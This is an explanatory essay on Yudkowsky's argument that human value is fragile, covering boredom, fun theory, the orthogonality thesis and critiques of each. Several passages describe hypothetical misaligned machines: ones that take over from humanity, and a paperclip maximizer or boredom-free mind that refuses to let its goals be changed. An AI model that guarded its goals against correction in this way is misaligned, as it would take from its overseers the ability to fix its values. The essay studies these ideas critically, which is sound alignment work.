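# Boredom, novelty and fun theory in the argument that human value is fragile

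## Where the argument came from

The fragility of value is the claim that losing or distorting one of several components of human value can remove nearly all the worth of the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this claim in January 2009 in the blog post *Value is Fragile*. His first example was a powerful mind that cares about almost everything humans do but lacks boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing again and again. It works out a single superb experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. In the weeks before, Yudkowsky had been writing about what he called fun theory, an account of what would make very long lives worth living in a future without hardship. Both sets of writing support the conclusion that the future of any machines that might take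 over from humanity will contain almost nothing of worth unless somebody takes care to pass human values on to them.

The expectation of a replay comes from a familiar problem in AI research, the choice between exploration (trying options whose value is unknown) and exploitation (repeating the best option known). Someone spending a month in a strange town will usually eat better by trying many restaurants in the first week and returning to the best of them in the last. Yudkowsky thought that most possible machine agents would treat the whole future this way, searching efficiently for a limited time and then repeating the best thing they had found. Humans keep wanting new things even after searching has stopped being useful. In his account, humans happened to evolve that way, and there is no reason to expect a machine to share the trait unless somebody builds it in.

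### Means, ends and maximizers

Whether a mind gives up novelty once the search is over depends on whether it wanted novelty for its own sake. Something wanted in this way is a terminal value, while an instrumental value is wanted only because it helps to get something else. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a person who wants chocolate, so wants to drive to the supermarket, and so wants the car keys. When an earthquake destroys the supermarket's chocolate, the person no longer wants the keys but still wants chocolate, and orders a chocolate pizza by telephone. A change in beliefs about the facts can remove an instrumental value, but it doesn't affect terminal values.

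Sorting one's own wants into terminal and instrumental ones is harder than the example suggests. English uses the same verb for both. A man "wants" to give his sister penicillin and "wants" to save her life, though he would fight to keep the drug away from her if he thought it would kill her. Yudkowsky concedes that people do not know their own terminal values and can easily make mistakes when they try to work them out. They could therefore be wrong about boredom too, and about whether humans want novelty for itself or for what it brings.

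An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the action with the highest average score on a fixed measure of outcomes. The measure is its utility function, U, which gives each possible outcome *o* a number, and this is where the agent's terminal values sit. Its beliefs supply P(*o* | *a*), the probability of outcome *o* given action *a*. For every action it computes

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

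adding up over all the outcomes, and it takes the action with the largest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chocolate is worth 10 and no chocolate is worth 0, that driving to the shop succeeds nine times in ten and telephoning six times in ten. Driving scores 9 and telephoning 6, so the agent drives. After the earthquake driving scores 0, and the agent picks up the telephone. U is the same before and after. The value of the car keys never appeared in U at all; it was a by-product of the probabilities.

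The stock example of such an agent is the paperclip maximizer, a capable machine whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips. It may study physics and build starships, but only to make more paperclips. Another example is orgasmium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure and nothing else. A machine whose only terminal value is pleasure might take apart people, cities and planets to make more orgasmium, because people spend much of their energy on things other than pleasure. The replayed experience is less alien than either. It could include friendship, danger and discovery, and most people would be glad to live through it once.

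### Why intelligence would not supply the missing value

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, his term for a terminal value. He named this the orthogonality thesis. It is the standard answer to the many people who hear of the paperclip maximizer and object that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to see that paperclips are pointless. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill can serve any goal. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and computing the decimals of pi forever.

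"More or less" allows for exceptions. A very stupid system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a very intelligent system whose urgent goal is to become stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception is a reason to expect intelligence to bring good values with it.

Bostrom also tries to keep the thesis independent of disputes in moral philosophy. It fits David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but it does not depend on that view. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday, and who will therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom replies that even if he is, he could still be an excellent planner, and skill at planning is what gives a machine power over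 the world. The thesis could also hold if there were objective moral facts that anyone who fully grasped them would feel bound to act on, because a machine could lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be formidable.

Yudkowsky had made a similar point in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, where he argued on physical grounds that no argument, however good, persuades every possible mind. A mind is a physical system, and its assent to an argument is an event inside it, such as a transistor putting out three volts. For any system that accepts a given argument, an engineer could specify a nearly identical one that rejects it.

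Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that a machine would find its own goals lacking and rewrite them. An agent that wants paperclips now can expect fewer of them if it stops wanting them later, so it has a reason to protect its final goals from change. He lists exceptions, including an agent that already has a final goal about what its goals should be, and one that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Intelligence alone does not make a mind with no distaste for repetition either kind of agent, and such a mind would not see the lack of that distaste as a flaw.

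Bostrom's thesis concerns which minds could exist and makes no claim about which ones engineers will build. In a footnote, he says only that the combinations are logically possible. He did believe that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to make than one with humanlike values, but that is a judgement about engineering and needs its own evidence. The fragility argument depends on that judgement or a similar one, because the possibility of machines without human values would have little practical importance if every machine people built had those values intact.

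### Moravec's heirs

Twenty years before *Value is Fragile*, Hans Moravec, the best-known writer on the replacement of humans by machines, was looking forward to it. Moravec directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. His book *Mind Children* came out in 1988, and Kirkus Reviews that year quoted his forecast that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. The publisher's description of the book used the phrase "artificial progeny", and Moravec meant the family language seriously. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) expected machines to reach the human level by 2040 and pass it by 2050, and he thought humans would want machines to surpass them, as parents want their children to. He also expected many people to move their own minds into machines.

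His reason for calm lies in a sentence that The Futurist (1999) picked out when it reported on the book. Intelligent machines, he wrote there, will grow from us, learn our skills and "share our goals and values". Someone who grants him that clause has little left to fear from the fragility argument, which is about machines that do not share them. Moravec and the later Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about robots as such than about whether the sharing happens by itself. Bostrom allows that it might in one case, where engineers copy a particular human brain in fine detail, and even there he warns that the copying, or later enhancement, could corrupt the values. (Some later defenders of machine succession do without the clause, and hold that heirs with quite different aims could also be worth having.)

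### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky also began as an optimist, but for a different reason from Moravec's. According to his post *That Tiny Note of Discord*, in 1997 he believed that any superintelligence, meaning a mind far beyond the human level, would automatically do what was right and would understand what that was better than humans could. He did not claim to know the nature of morality himself. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, he adds that by 1999 he thought he had no moral knowledge at all. For all he knew, morality might require the extermination of the human species, and if it did, he saw no virtue in opposing it. He thought a superintelligence with nothing built into it would find the answer by reasoning.

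Yudkowsky's view began to shift slightly in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to have no meaning. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute. To treat them fairly, he needed a fallback morality in case a superintelligence found no moral truth to follow, and he began to ask how a programmer would write one down. He now says that his reasons for taking up the question mattered far less than having to think about morality in technical detail for the first time, without relying on an essence of rightness. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* then set out design features meant to make an AI benevolent. At this stage he regarded such design as a precaution and still doubted that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

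*Singularity Fun Theory*, a page on his website dated 25 January 2002, shows him partly holding each view. He argues that a greatly enhanced mind need never run out of fun, but adds that if there is an objective morality, fun would probably turn out to have nothing to do with the real problem, in which case the page is irrelevant.

He gave up the old view some time after that, prompted by a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The plot involved a device that makes a chosen outcome happen without any thinking. He already had two examples of processes that produce improbable results, human intelligence and natural selection, and the device made a third. He decided that all three squeeze the future into a narrow region of what is possible, and he called anything that does this an optimization process. *My Naturalistic Awakening*, which a LessWrong rerun dates to 25 September 2008, describes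 the effect this had on him. An optimization process questions its goals only if such questioning is part of how it works, even though it is easy to imagine a mind with goals stopping to ask whether they are the right ones. It will steer toward any outcome, depending on the utility function somebody puts into it.

He then reconsidered the AI he had designed in 1997, which was supposed to find its own purpose. He concluded that, so far as the design was coherent, the AI would have wiped out humanity and filled its surroundings with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. In the vocabulary above, it would have accumulated things of instrumental value with no terminal value for them to serve.

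Yudkowsky wrote these recollections six to eleven years after the events. He admits that he cannot bear to reread his old writing, that people who were present have already corrected him once, and that he is unsure of the years. A commenter on the September post thought most of the change came about a year earlier than he said. The January 2002 page is better evidence because he wrote it at the time, and it still contains the reservation about objective morality.

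Other commenters addressed the argument itself. One, writing as Roko, objected that not every mind is a utility maximizer, and that he had seen no evidence that minds able to rewrite themselves tend to become one. Yudkowsky answered that he did not regard humans as utility maximizers either, but that the insight still held. Roko's example was a program that switches forever between two states, A and B. Another commenter pointed out that this program maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to alternation and 0 to everything else. Roko replied that if utility functions may score whole histories, then every agent is trivially a maximizer. The exchange is relevant to boredom because a taste for variety is a preference about histories, since no single moment is repetitive by itself. Nothing in the mathematics rules out such a preference, so an expected utility maximizer can value novelty as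 much as any human if its utility function includes novelty. Yudkowsky worried that most possible utility functions would not include it.

After giving up his old view of morality, he came to think that people who ask what is right are already using standards in their own brains. These standards give them a place to start, such as the judgment that joy is better than sorrow, which holds until further reflection counts against it. He therefore did not conclude that anything goes. A mind with none of these standards would have no way to find them and no reason to look. One reader of *Could Anything Be Right?* objected that standards written in human DNA are as arbitrary as a stone tablet that commands murder, even if people can know them. This is a fair point against any claim that human values have special authority, but it is a weaker objection to the forecast about machines, because even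 if human values are arbitrary, a machine built without them will not discover them by thinking harder.

In 2002 Yudkowsky could treat fun as a side issue that objective morality might make irrelevant. Once he no longer expected a superintelligence to discover what is worthwhile, somebody had to say what human value contained before building one. He returned to the subject on Overcoming Bias, a blog he wrote with the economist Robin Hanson, starting with "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun" on 17 December 2008. "In Praise of Boredom" followed on 18 January 2009, a guide to the series on 25 January, and "31 Laws of Fun" on 26 January. *Value is Fragile* appeared on 29 January. Yudkowsky estimated that it drew on three-quarters of everything he had posted on the blog and that a summary would take him more than a day, so he gave his readers the conclusion.

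## The case that losing one value can empty the future

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky concludes that the future will contain almost nothing of worth without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". By metamorals he means, roughly, the standards people use to judge and revise their morals. If things go right, he expects a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not share and whose life stories he could never understand. He claims that such a galaxy will exist only if human values help to create it, and that the alternative is dull.

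The essay never sets out its steps in order. They are roughly these:

1. Human value has many components, and they do not all follow from one another.
2. Valuable things come into being because some agent wants them and acts to get them.
3. A mind that lacks a component of human value will not acquire it just by being intelligent or by surviving.
4. A powerful mind that lacks one component will steer the future toward whatever scores highest on the components it has.
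5. For several components, the future that scores highest without them has almost no worth.
6. Once such a mind controls the future, nobody remains who both wants the missing component back and can restore it.

Therefore, unless somebody passes human values on in detail, the future will very probably contain almost nothing of worth.

### Three minds with one thing missing

Yudkowsky describes three minds, each missing one part of human value, to support the claim that losing a single value can remove almost all of the future's worth. The best known is the mind without boredom, which replays the same experience endlessly.

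A simple calculation shows how leaving out a dislike of repetition could have such a large effect. Suppose a mind has many time slots to fill and gives each possible experience a score. If it has no dislike of repetition, its total is the sum of the scores, and it gets the largest total by putting the best experience in every slot. Even if the best experience scores 100 and a million others score 99, the others never happen. But if an experience counts for only half the second time, 100 followed by 99 beats 100 followed by 50, so the mind chooses a different experience for the second slot.

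This future keeps one superb experience but loses everything that requires one moment to differ from another, such as growing up or finishing a piece of work and starting the next. Yudkowsky gives no further argument that the result is worthless. He expects readers to agree once he has described it, but not all of them do.

A mind that lacked only boredom would still want to learn things, and nobody can learn the same thing twice without forgetting it in between. It would replay one experience over and over only if no other human value favours change over time, or if it were content with the feeling of learning. Yudkowsky later offered a milder version, in which an alien species shares nearly all human values but gets bored much less easily. It uses most of its computing power to repeat one peak experience, with slightly different pixel colours each time.

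In Yudkowsky's next case, the mind goes wrong by being content with the feeling. It knows exactly which feelings humans most enjoy, but it has lost the idea that those feelings ought to be about something real. Yudkowsky says it has become "its own experience machine". It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things.

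The philosopher Robert Nozick described the original experience machine in 1974. Scientists offer to float you in a tank with electrodes on your brain and give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While inside, you believe it is all really happening. Nozick thought people have reason to refuse, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and the tank gives them only the feeling of it.

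In Yudkowsky's version, all the feelings remain, including the feeling of novelty, but the discoveries, the lover and the friend are gone. He calls this future boring and repetitive because the mind's sense of meeting incredible novelty is false. Nozick's thought experiment gives him only partial support. Refusing the machine is evidence that a life inside it lacks something important, but someone can refuse and still think that such a life is much better than no life at all. So refusal isn't evidence that a universe full of such minds would be worth almost nothing.

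The opposite case is a machine with every human value except the value of subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries but feels nothing, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky calls this worthless because he thinks a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist. He admits he doesn't know whether such a machine is possible, since consciousness still confuses him to some extent.

This last verdict should have the widest support. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself, have to agree that a universe without experience is worth nothing. But they need not object to the replay or the false discoveries if these feel good, and they might even think the replay is the best future available. So a reader can accept that one missing value could empty the future and still reject the example about boredom.

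### Which losses matter, and why they would last

Yudkowsky qualifies the claim, writing that "Not every single blow will shatter all value", though he thinks more than one would. He doesn't list the losses that would leave some value, or give a test for telling them apart from those that would leave none. Losing the wish for honour and esteem would plausibly leave some. A future in which nobody cared about reputation would lack something, but few people would call it empty.

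The number of critical components makes a large practical difference. Suppose, for illustration, that the builders of a machine have a 90 per cent chance of getting each component right, independently of the others. They would succeed 81 per cent of the time if two components were critical, but only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰) if ten were. The three deletions give some idea of what a critical component might be, but they don't show how many there are.

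When a library burns down, its readers still want books and can build another. Yudkowsky thinks a lost value is different because the wish to have it back disappears too. He writes that "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back". If boredom were lost, for example, nobody would find the resulting future boring. This is why he puts so much weight on the principle that valuable things appear only when something that values them takes action.

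Whether the loss is permanent also depends on who holds power. If people who still cared about novelty had enough influence, they could undo the damage, or at least keep part of the universe for themselves. Yudkowsky imagines that their values have been obliterated. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) restate the argument for an academic book in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They explicitly assume a single AI for simplicity, and note that several AIs competing for resources could produce even less predictable results.

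### Would a superintelligence not see its mistake?

Yudkowsky imagines an opponent who objects that no superintelligence could be so badly wrong about what to do. Even if its utility function favored collecting feelings of discovery without discoveries, the opponent argues, the superintelligence would notice that the function was wrong and rewrite it.

The reply is that the mind has only its own standards to judge by, which is also why Bostrom expects agents to protect their goals. Suppose the mind without boredom considers giving itself boredom. It now repeats one experience that scores 100, and it predicts that after the change it would have varied experiences that score 80 on average. It judges both futures by its present scores, so it declines, because the change would lower its score by an average of 20 points per slot. It may understand that humans would call its life a waste. According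 to the LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value*, a paperclip maximizer does not disagree with humans about morality, just as humans do not disagree with it about which action leads to the most paperclips. Its design makes it take that action rather than the moral one. People who expect it to see that its goal is stupid are judging by their own values, which rank paperclips low.

This argument works well against a paperclip maximizer but less well against a mind with nearly all of human value, because humans sometimes want desires they lack. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a sociopath, Anthony, who reads about the psychology of altruism and wishes that he desired to help others. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom keeps almost all the human metamorals, so it could also want desires it lacks. It might decide that endless replay conflicts with its love of learning, and ask to be given the capacity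 for boredom.

Yudkowsky's argument requires that nothing in the remaining values leads back to the lost one. He makes a similar claim about human values in general in his earlier post *Fake Utility Functions*, where he says that the brain contains "a thousand shards of desire" and that people did not derive the love between parent and child from any other value. It seems right that a mother needs no complicated moral philosophy to love her daughter. It is less obvious that boredom is independent of other values, because it is closely related to curiosity and ambition, and *Value is Fragile* does not defend that claim.

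### Complexity is one claim and fragility another

The usual evidence that human values do not reduce to one thing is a list by William Frankena, an American moral philosopher, of what many people and cultures seem to value for its own sake. Its eighteen entries are life, consciousness and activity; health; pleasure; happiness; truth; knowledge; beauty; aesthetic experience; virtue; love and friendship; the just distribution of good and bad things; harmony in one's own life; power and achievement; self-expression; freedom; peace and security; "adventure and novelty"; and reputation and esteem. Each of Yudkowsky's three minds lacks something on the list: novelty, knowledge of what is true, or consciousness.

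Some of the things people value may be only means to others. Freedom makes people happier, for instance, so perhaps they want it for the sake of happiness. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on a reference site about making AI safe, suggests testing this by asking what a very powerful agent would do to make people happier. An agent with little power might well give people slightly more freedom. An agent with enough power to do anything would skip the freedom and produce a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. If that outcome seems to leave something out, people don't value freedom only as a means to happiness. The test relies on intuitions about very odd futures, but it explains why values that occur together in ordinary life could separate under a powerful optimizer.

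Complexity of value is the claim that the list of human values is as long as it looks, and that no short rule generates it. Mathematicians measure this kind of length by Kolmogorov complexity, the size of the shortest program that produces a given thing. Arbital illustrates the claim with an imaginary conversation in which a programmer tries to tell an AI what worthwhile happiness is. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction a human in a simulated world. The programmer explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a human relationship a good one. With each answer, the programmer gives the AI information it could not have worked out from the earlier answers.

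Arbital also offers a general reason to doubt that anybody will find a short rule for human values: most strings of data can't be compressed. Only about one in 10²⁴ strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990, because ten bytes are 80 bits. But that figure is for strings picked at random, and human values were not. The same argument would count against a short rule for finding the truth, yet Arbital holds that preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence is such a rule. Because truth-finding has this simple core, brains that evolved to find fruit trees and spot enemies could later discover general relativity. Arbital claims that morality has no such core, so a machine that handles many moral problems well may still fail on an unfamiliar one. The best support for this claim is the record of failed attempts to reduce morality to something simple, such as Jeremy Bentham's attempt to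 reduce all value to pleasure.

Yudkowsky writes that value is fragile as well as complicated, which means that leaving out part of its description can lose much more than that part of the value. In Arbital's example, worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes to describe, and an AI given 950 of them may create none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it. The LessWrong wiki compares this to dialling a telephone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which doesn't connect you to somebody 90 per cent similar to your friend.

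The complexity of value does not imply its fragility, or the reverse. A telephone book is complex, but losing one entry leaves the rest as useful as before, and the same could be true of values. "As much conscious pleasure as possible" is about as simple as a goal can be, but without the word "conscious" it might produce a universe in which nobody feels anything. Frankena's list is therefore good evidence that value is complex but almost no evidence that it is fragile. To judge fragility, one has to look at how values depend on each other, and whether losing one only lowers the total value or eliminates it.

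*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* argues that, although human values are complex, agents who inherited all of them faithfully could still create a simple future. If so, a simple future would not by itself prove that a value had been left out.

### The argument in 2011 and 2012

Yudkowsky (2011) presented the case to a conference of AI researchers in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. Friendly AI was his name for the problem of making sure that a self-improving machine, eventually far more intelligent than people, turns out well. People commonly reacted to the problem either by immediately proposing a simple design that would supposedly be enough, or by saying that constraining our creations was unnecessary or undesirable. Yudkowsky answered both groups that the problem has a solution, but not a simple one, and that a wise strategy would have the machine learn human values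 in detail and use them as a starting point for further reflection. This advice is more constructive than anything in his 2009 essay, which mostly warns against a future that human values don't guide.

According to a longer version of the paper, people underestimate the difficulty because, when they imagine a machine pursuing a goal, they consider only methods they would find acceptable and picture something inside the machine that reads its code with common sense. Yudkowsky had touched on this in *Value is Fragile*, where he says that people imagining alien futures will picture strange worlds to appreciate and probably won't picture one that is simply awful.

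A popular e-book chapter, *Value is Complex and Fragile*, reprints the three deletions and makes the same point with the Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever its user asks for without understanding it. A man in a wheelchair asks it to get his mother out of a burning building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. He rewinds time and adds conditions until she is sitting safely beside him, but he never thinks to mention the firemen, and twelve of the thirteen who went in are dead or crippled.

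Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a "Golem Genie" which announces that in fifty years it will enforce one moral theory throughout the universe, forever. It has enormous power and takes every instruction literally. If told to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience. If told to minimize human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it may find it easiest to rewire people so that they want only to lie quietly on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm take our dislike of the looped minds as a sign that we value more than pleasure, and suggest that readers test other moral theories in the same way. They concede that they can't show that every theory would fail.

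They also turned to psychology for better evidence than intuitions about genies. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Few of the men noticed the switch. The rest readily explained their choice, and some praised the smile of a woman they had rejected. People who can be this wrong about a choice they made moments ago are unlikely to write down a complete account of what they value.

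All this makes it hard to believe that anybody could specify human values by hand, but it is weaker evidence that value is fragile. The genie's moral theories each leave out most of Frankena's list, while Yudkowsky's original minds leave out only one item, so the disasters that follow from a single crude principle don't show how bad a near miss would be. Muehlhauser and Helm even give a reason to hope that the values a machine needs are simpler than our present ones. They favour building it around the values people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wish to have, and they think these might be simpler. For example, a person who could choose her own preferences might not keep the craving for ice cream. The LessWrong wiki similarly allows that perhaps only some of our values matter morally, and that those few could be manageable.

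### What the essay takes for granted

*Value is Fragile* argues for only part of its case and relies on earlier posts for the rest. It presents the three deletions and the principle that valuable things need somebody to want them, and it explains why a loss would be permanent. It assumes, from the earlier posts, that human value has many irreducible parts and that a mind will not correct its own utility function. It also takes from them the distinction between terminal and instrumental values and the forecast about exploration and exploitation.

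The argument also borrows the premise that natural selection favoured creatures that left more offspring without giving them the goal of leaving offspring. It gave them separate drives that happened to have that effect, and those drives persist even when they no longer have it. People enjoy sugar, for example, even when they don't need it. On this account, boredom may have begun as a useful push away from unproductive habits and then become something that humans feel unconditionally. That would explain how a terminal value could come from a merely useful one. It doesn't show that other minds would lack boredom, and whether every capable mind would need some dislike of repetition is a separate dispute.

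The premise with the least support is Yudkowsky's claim that "the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers" would end in repetition. There are infinitely many possible utility functions, so "majority" has no meaning without a way to weight them, and the essay doesn't give one. Engineers also won't pick a utility function at random.

Near the end, Yudkowsky lists what he thinks even a reader unattached to human ways would want from the future. It should contain sentient beings who enjoy their experiences, do not have the same one over and over, and care about something besides their own pleasant feelings. They should learn, discover and choose freely. He says these "short English words" have hidden details, and refers the reader to fun theory for them.

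## What fun theory says a good future must keep

Yudkowsky wrote fun theory partly in reply to a passage in *Permutation City*, Greg Egan's novel about people who live on as software. One of them, Peer, has carved 162,329 table legs and is looking forward to the two hundred thousandth. His exoself, a program that oversees his mind, gives him a new vocation at random intervals, and each one absorbs him completely while it lasts. Earlier, he spent sixty-seven years studying the human brain, then wrote more than three hundred comic operas, then read every higher mathematics text in the central library and contributed several important results to group theory.

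In *Complex Novelty*, a December 2008 post, Yudkowsky calls this passage "utterly horrifying". He doesn't know whether he could bring himself to try for a future that held nothing better. He objects that Peer altered his own mind to find table legs fascinating. Someone who would do that, he argues, might as well alter himself to love tic-tac-toe, or to lie motionless on a pillow having orgasms. He also objects that Peer learns nothing from the latest leg that he hadn't learned from the 162,328 before it.

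Peer is content and can imagine nothing more satisfying than his work. This makes him much like the mind without boredom in *Value is Fragile*, except that his exoself will eventually move him to a different pursuit. Yudkowsky thinks Peer ought to be bored even though he isn't, so he needs an account of boredom that explains why Peer should be.

Some readers took Peer's side. One asked whether Yudkowsky would allow at least four legs, enough to make a table, and wanted more respect for the pleasure of doing things that teach nothing. Another imagined the carver finding something crawling in the 89,402nd piece of wood and having to rethink everything about table legs. A third disputed Yudkowsky's reading of the novel. Yudkowsky treats Peer as someone who has run out of better things to do, but Peer's exoself picks his tasks at random, and carving table legs happened to come after mathematics.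 The passage supports this reader. Peer is therefore poor evidence that Egan thought people who live long enough must run out of worthwhile things to do, though he is a good example of a life that many people would not want.

### Novelty as learning

Yudkowsky holds that an activity is new to someone if it teaches them something they haven't already learned. His main example is the Rubik's Cube. A beginner who works at it for long enough discovers that some sequences of moves swap a few pieces and leave almost everything else in place. The beginner also encounters parity, an odd-or-even property of arrangements that no legal move can change, which makes some positions unreachable. Yudkowsky encountered parity himself as a boy. After struggling with a cube on and off for months, he applied the methods in a library book and found that somebody had taken the cube apart and put it back together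 in a position that couldn't be solved.

A second scrambled Rubik's Cube may still be difficult and fun, but it doesn't bring the same shock as the first. A larger cube, or even a four-dimensional one, probably teaches less than the first did, because the solver already knows about parity and useful sequences of moves. Yudkowsky writes that "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun". Deeper insights spoil more future problems by making them easy.

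This has the awkward consequence that a cleverer mind should run out of interesting problems sooner, because it gets more general lessons from each one. Chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a human within an hour. If long life threatens people with boredom, they could apparently solve the problem by becoming so stupid that every table leg was a new challenge.

Yudkowsky answers that a chimpanzee never has the insights a Rubik's Cube offers. He calls the range of things a mind could find new and worth doing its "fun space", and he thinks the difference between human and chimpanzee fun space is greater than the difference in brain size. Greater intelligence makes more new pleasures possible than it takes away.

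### What is allowed to repeat

Taken literally, the learning account rules out too much. Breathing teaches us nothing, but getting bored with it would be a disaster. MinibearRex's (2013) summary in a rerun of *In Praise of Boredom* puts thinking in the same class. People do want to get bored with replaying the same level of a video game, and they don't want a new shade of pixels to make it count as a different game.

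Yudkowsky therefore exempts two kinds of repetition. The first covers processes, such as breathing and cell division, that are so basic or have so few variations that a mind couldn't avoid repeating them, and that it needs in order to do anything interesting. The second covers lasting commitments, such as reasoning or caring about other conscious beings, that leave room for an immense number of different acts. If a scientist grew sick of changing her beliefs in response to evidence and decided to believe whatever she read on an internet forum, her escape from monotony wouldn't be worth having. Novelty matters between these two levels, in what people learn and do, which is what Yudkowsky means by mid-level novelty.

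Yudkowsky uses a conscious chess program to illustrate how understanding one's own thinking could make varied activities seem the same. The program plays new opponents and finds new plans, and no two games look alike to it. Then it gains the ability to watch its own code running, and sees the same routines evaluate positions and sort possible moves in every game. The games haven't changed, but they now look to it like one activity. Yudkowsky has a small fear that something similar would happen to him if he ever fully understood how intelligence works, since every new situation would become one more occasion for being intelligent. He doesn't expect this, because knowing in outline what the brain does is different from watching each step, and knowing the rules for updating beliefs hasn't made learning dull for him. A mind that could edit itself could also keep its own workings from boring it.

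Yudkowsky had already reached this solution in his 2002 page *Singularity Fun Theory*. In it, a woman called Carol carries out by hand, one symbol at a time, the computations of a superintelligence that is having fun. Carol sees only the symbols and soon gets bored, while the superintelligence does not. Yudkowsky advises a mind that can see both levels to switch off boredom for the lower one. He gives the example of the part of the brain that handles vision, which never tires of images.

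However, Peer also switched boredom off at a chosen level, so Yudkowsky needs a reason why this is acceptable for machinery but not for table legs. His reason is that the machinery serves other activities that are new, while the table legs are the whole activity. This distinction seems fair, but it depends on someone deciding which level of description matters, and the chess program shows that a mind can describe the same life in more than one way.

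Yudkowsky also says that the learning account describes how boredom should work in the long run, and that human boredom probably doesn't work that way now. He expects the actual emotion to depend on cruder things, such as how predictable a sensation is and how much effort a task seems to take. So the terminal value he defends, a steady trickle of mid-level novelty, is a tidied version of what people have. How strong boredom should be also depends on human values. He illustrates this by imagining aliens who get bored more easily than people, and who might look at one day of one human's life and never bother with the rest of the species.

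### How much there is to learn

A future can be full of novelty only if enough new experiences are possible. According to the LessWrong wiki, conservatives routinely use endless boredom as a knockdown argument against research on longer lifespans, and philosophers have long disputed whether immortality would be tedious. Yudkowsky replies with an argument about the size of fun space, the range of possible fun experiences.

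The problems that suit a given mind lie between those it finds trivial and those it can't make any progress on. As the mind learns, some problems become too easy to bother with, while others that were hopeless become merely very hard. Someone who has solved the Rubik's Cube will find it easier to invent group theory, the branch of mathematics that describes such moves. Some insights are out of reach without earlier ones. Growth in intelligence also changes which problems are too easy or too hard, on a larger scale than learning does.

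Yudkowsky roughly estimates that the number of problems a mind can represent grows like 2ᴺ, where N is something like the size of the mind. Most of those problems are not fun, and many teach the same lesson as others, so he supposes that the number of fun ones grows only like N², which he calls a ridiculously tiny rate. At N = 10, there would be 100 fun problems among 1,024. At N = 100, there would be 10,000 among roughly 10³⁰, which is a much smaller share but a hundred times as many. He concludes that there would still be more fun problems than anyone could use up while staying at one level of intelligence.

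The comparison leaves out speed. A larger mind also learns faster, so it gets through its fun space faster. If its speed grows in proportion to N, exhausting N² problems takes time proportional to N, and larger minds take longer to run out. If its speed grows like N³, they run out sooner. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate either rate or give a unit for measuring them, so he shows only how fun could outlast a growing mind. In 2002 he had made a stronger claim, that fun space seems to grow exponentially with each step in intelligence. His evidence was the single step from apes to humans, and he admitted that he lacked the mathematics to prove the claim.

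He prefers to argue from experience. He imagines collecting everything people have ever learned about science and each other, along with every original story and every way of living anyone has tried, and keeping only one example of each lesson. He doubts that all of it would fit into a single human brain without the mind falling apart, and humans have surely not finished exploring. He expects people in a good future to become smarter and move on before they have seen more than a tiny fraction of what their old level of intelligence offered. For someone like him, who plays computer games by killing every monster to collect every point, leaving so much unexplored would be as much tragedy as an improved existence could need.

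### The Busy Beaver numbers

The stock of deep ideas could still be limited. A mind that had learned them all might have to settle for shallower ones, until the only new things left to enjoy were facts like 845 times 109 being 92,105. Yudkowsky's evidence against this comes from the theory of computation.

A Turing machine is an idealized computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. The table has one entry for each state, so the number of states N measures how complicated the machine is. Some machines eventually stop and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number BB(N) is the largest number of steps that any N-state machine with two symbols can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

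No program can compute BB(N) for every N. Such a program would let anyone find out whether a given machine ever stops, by computing BB(N) for machines of that size and running the machine for that many steps. If it was still running after that, it would never stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can settle this question for all machines. So any methods people have for finding Busy Beaver numbers will eventually fail, and people will need new ones. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign of an infinite series of insights that no earlier insight contains, though he calls the argument suggestive but not conclusive.

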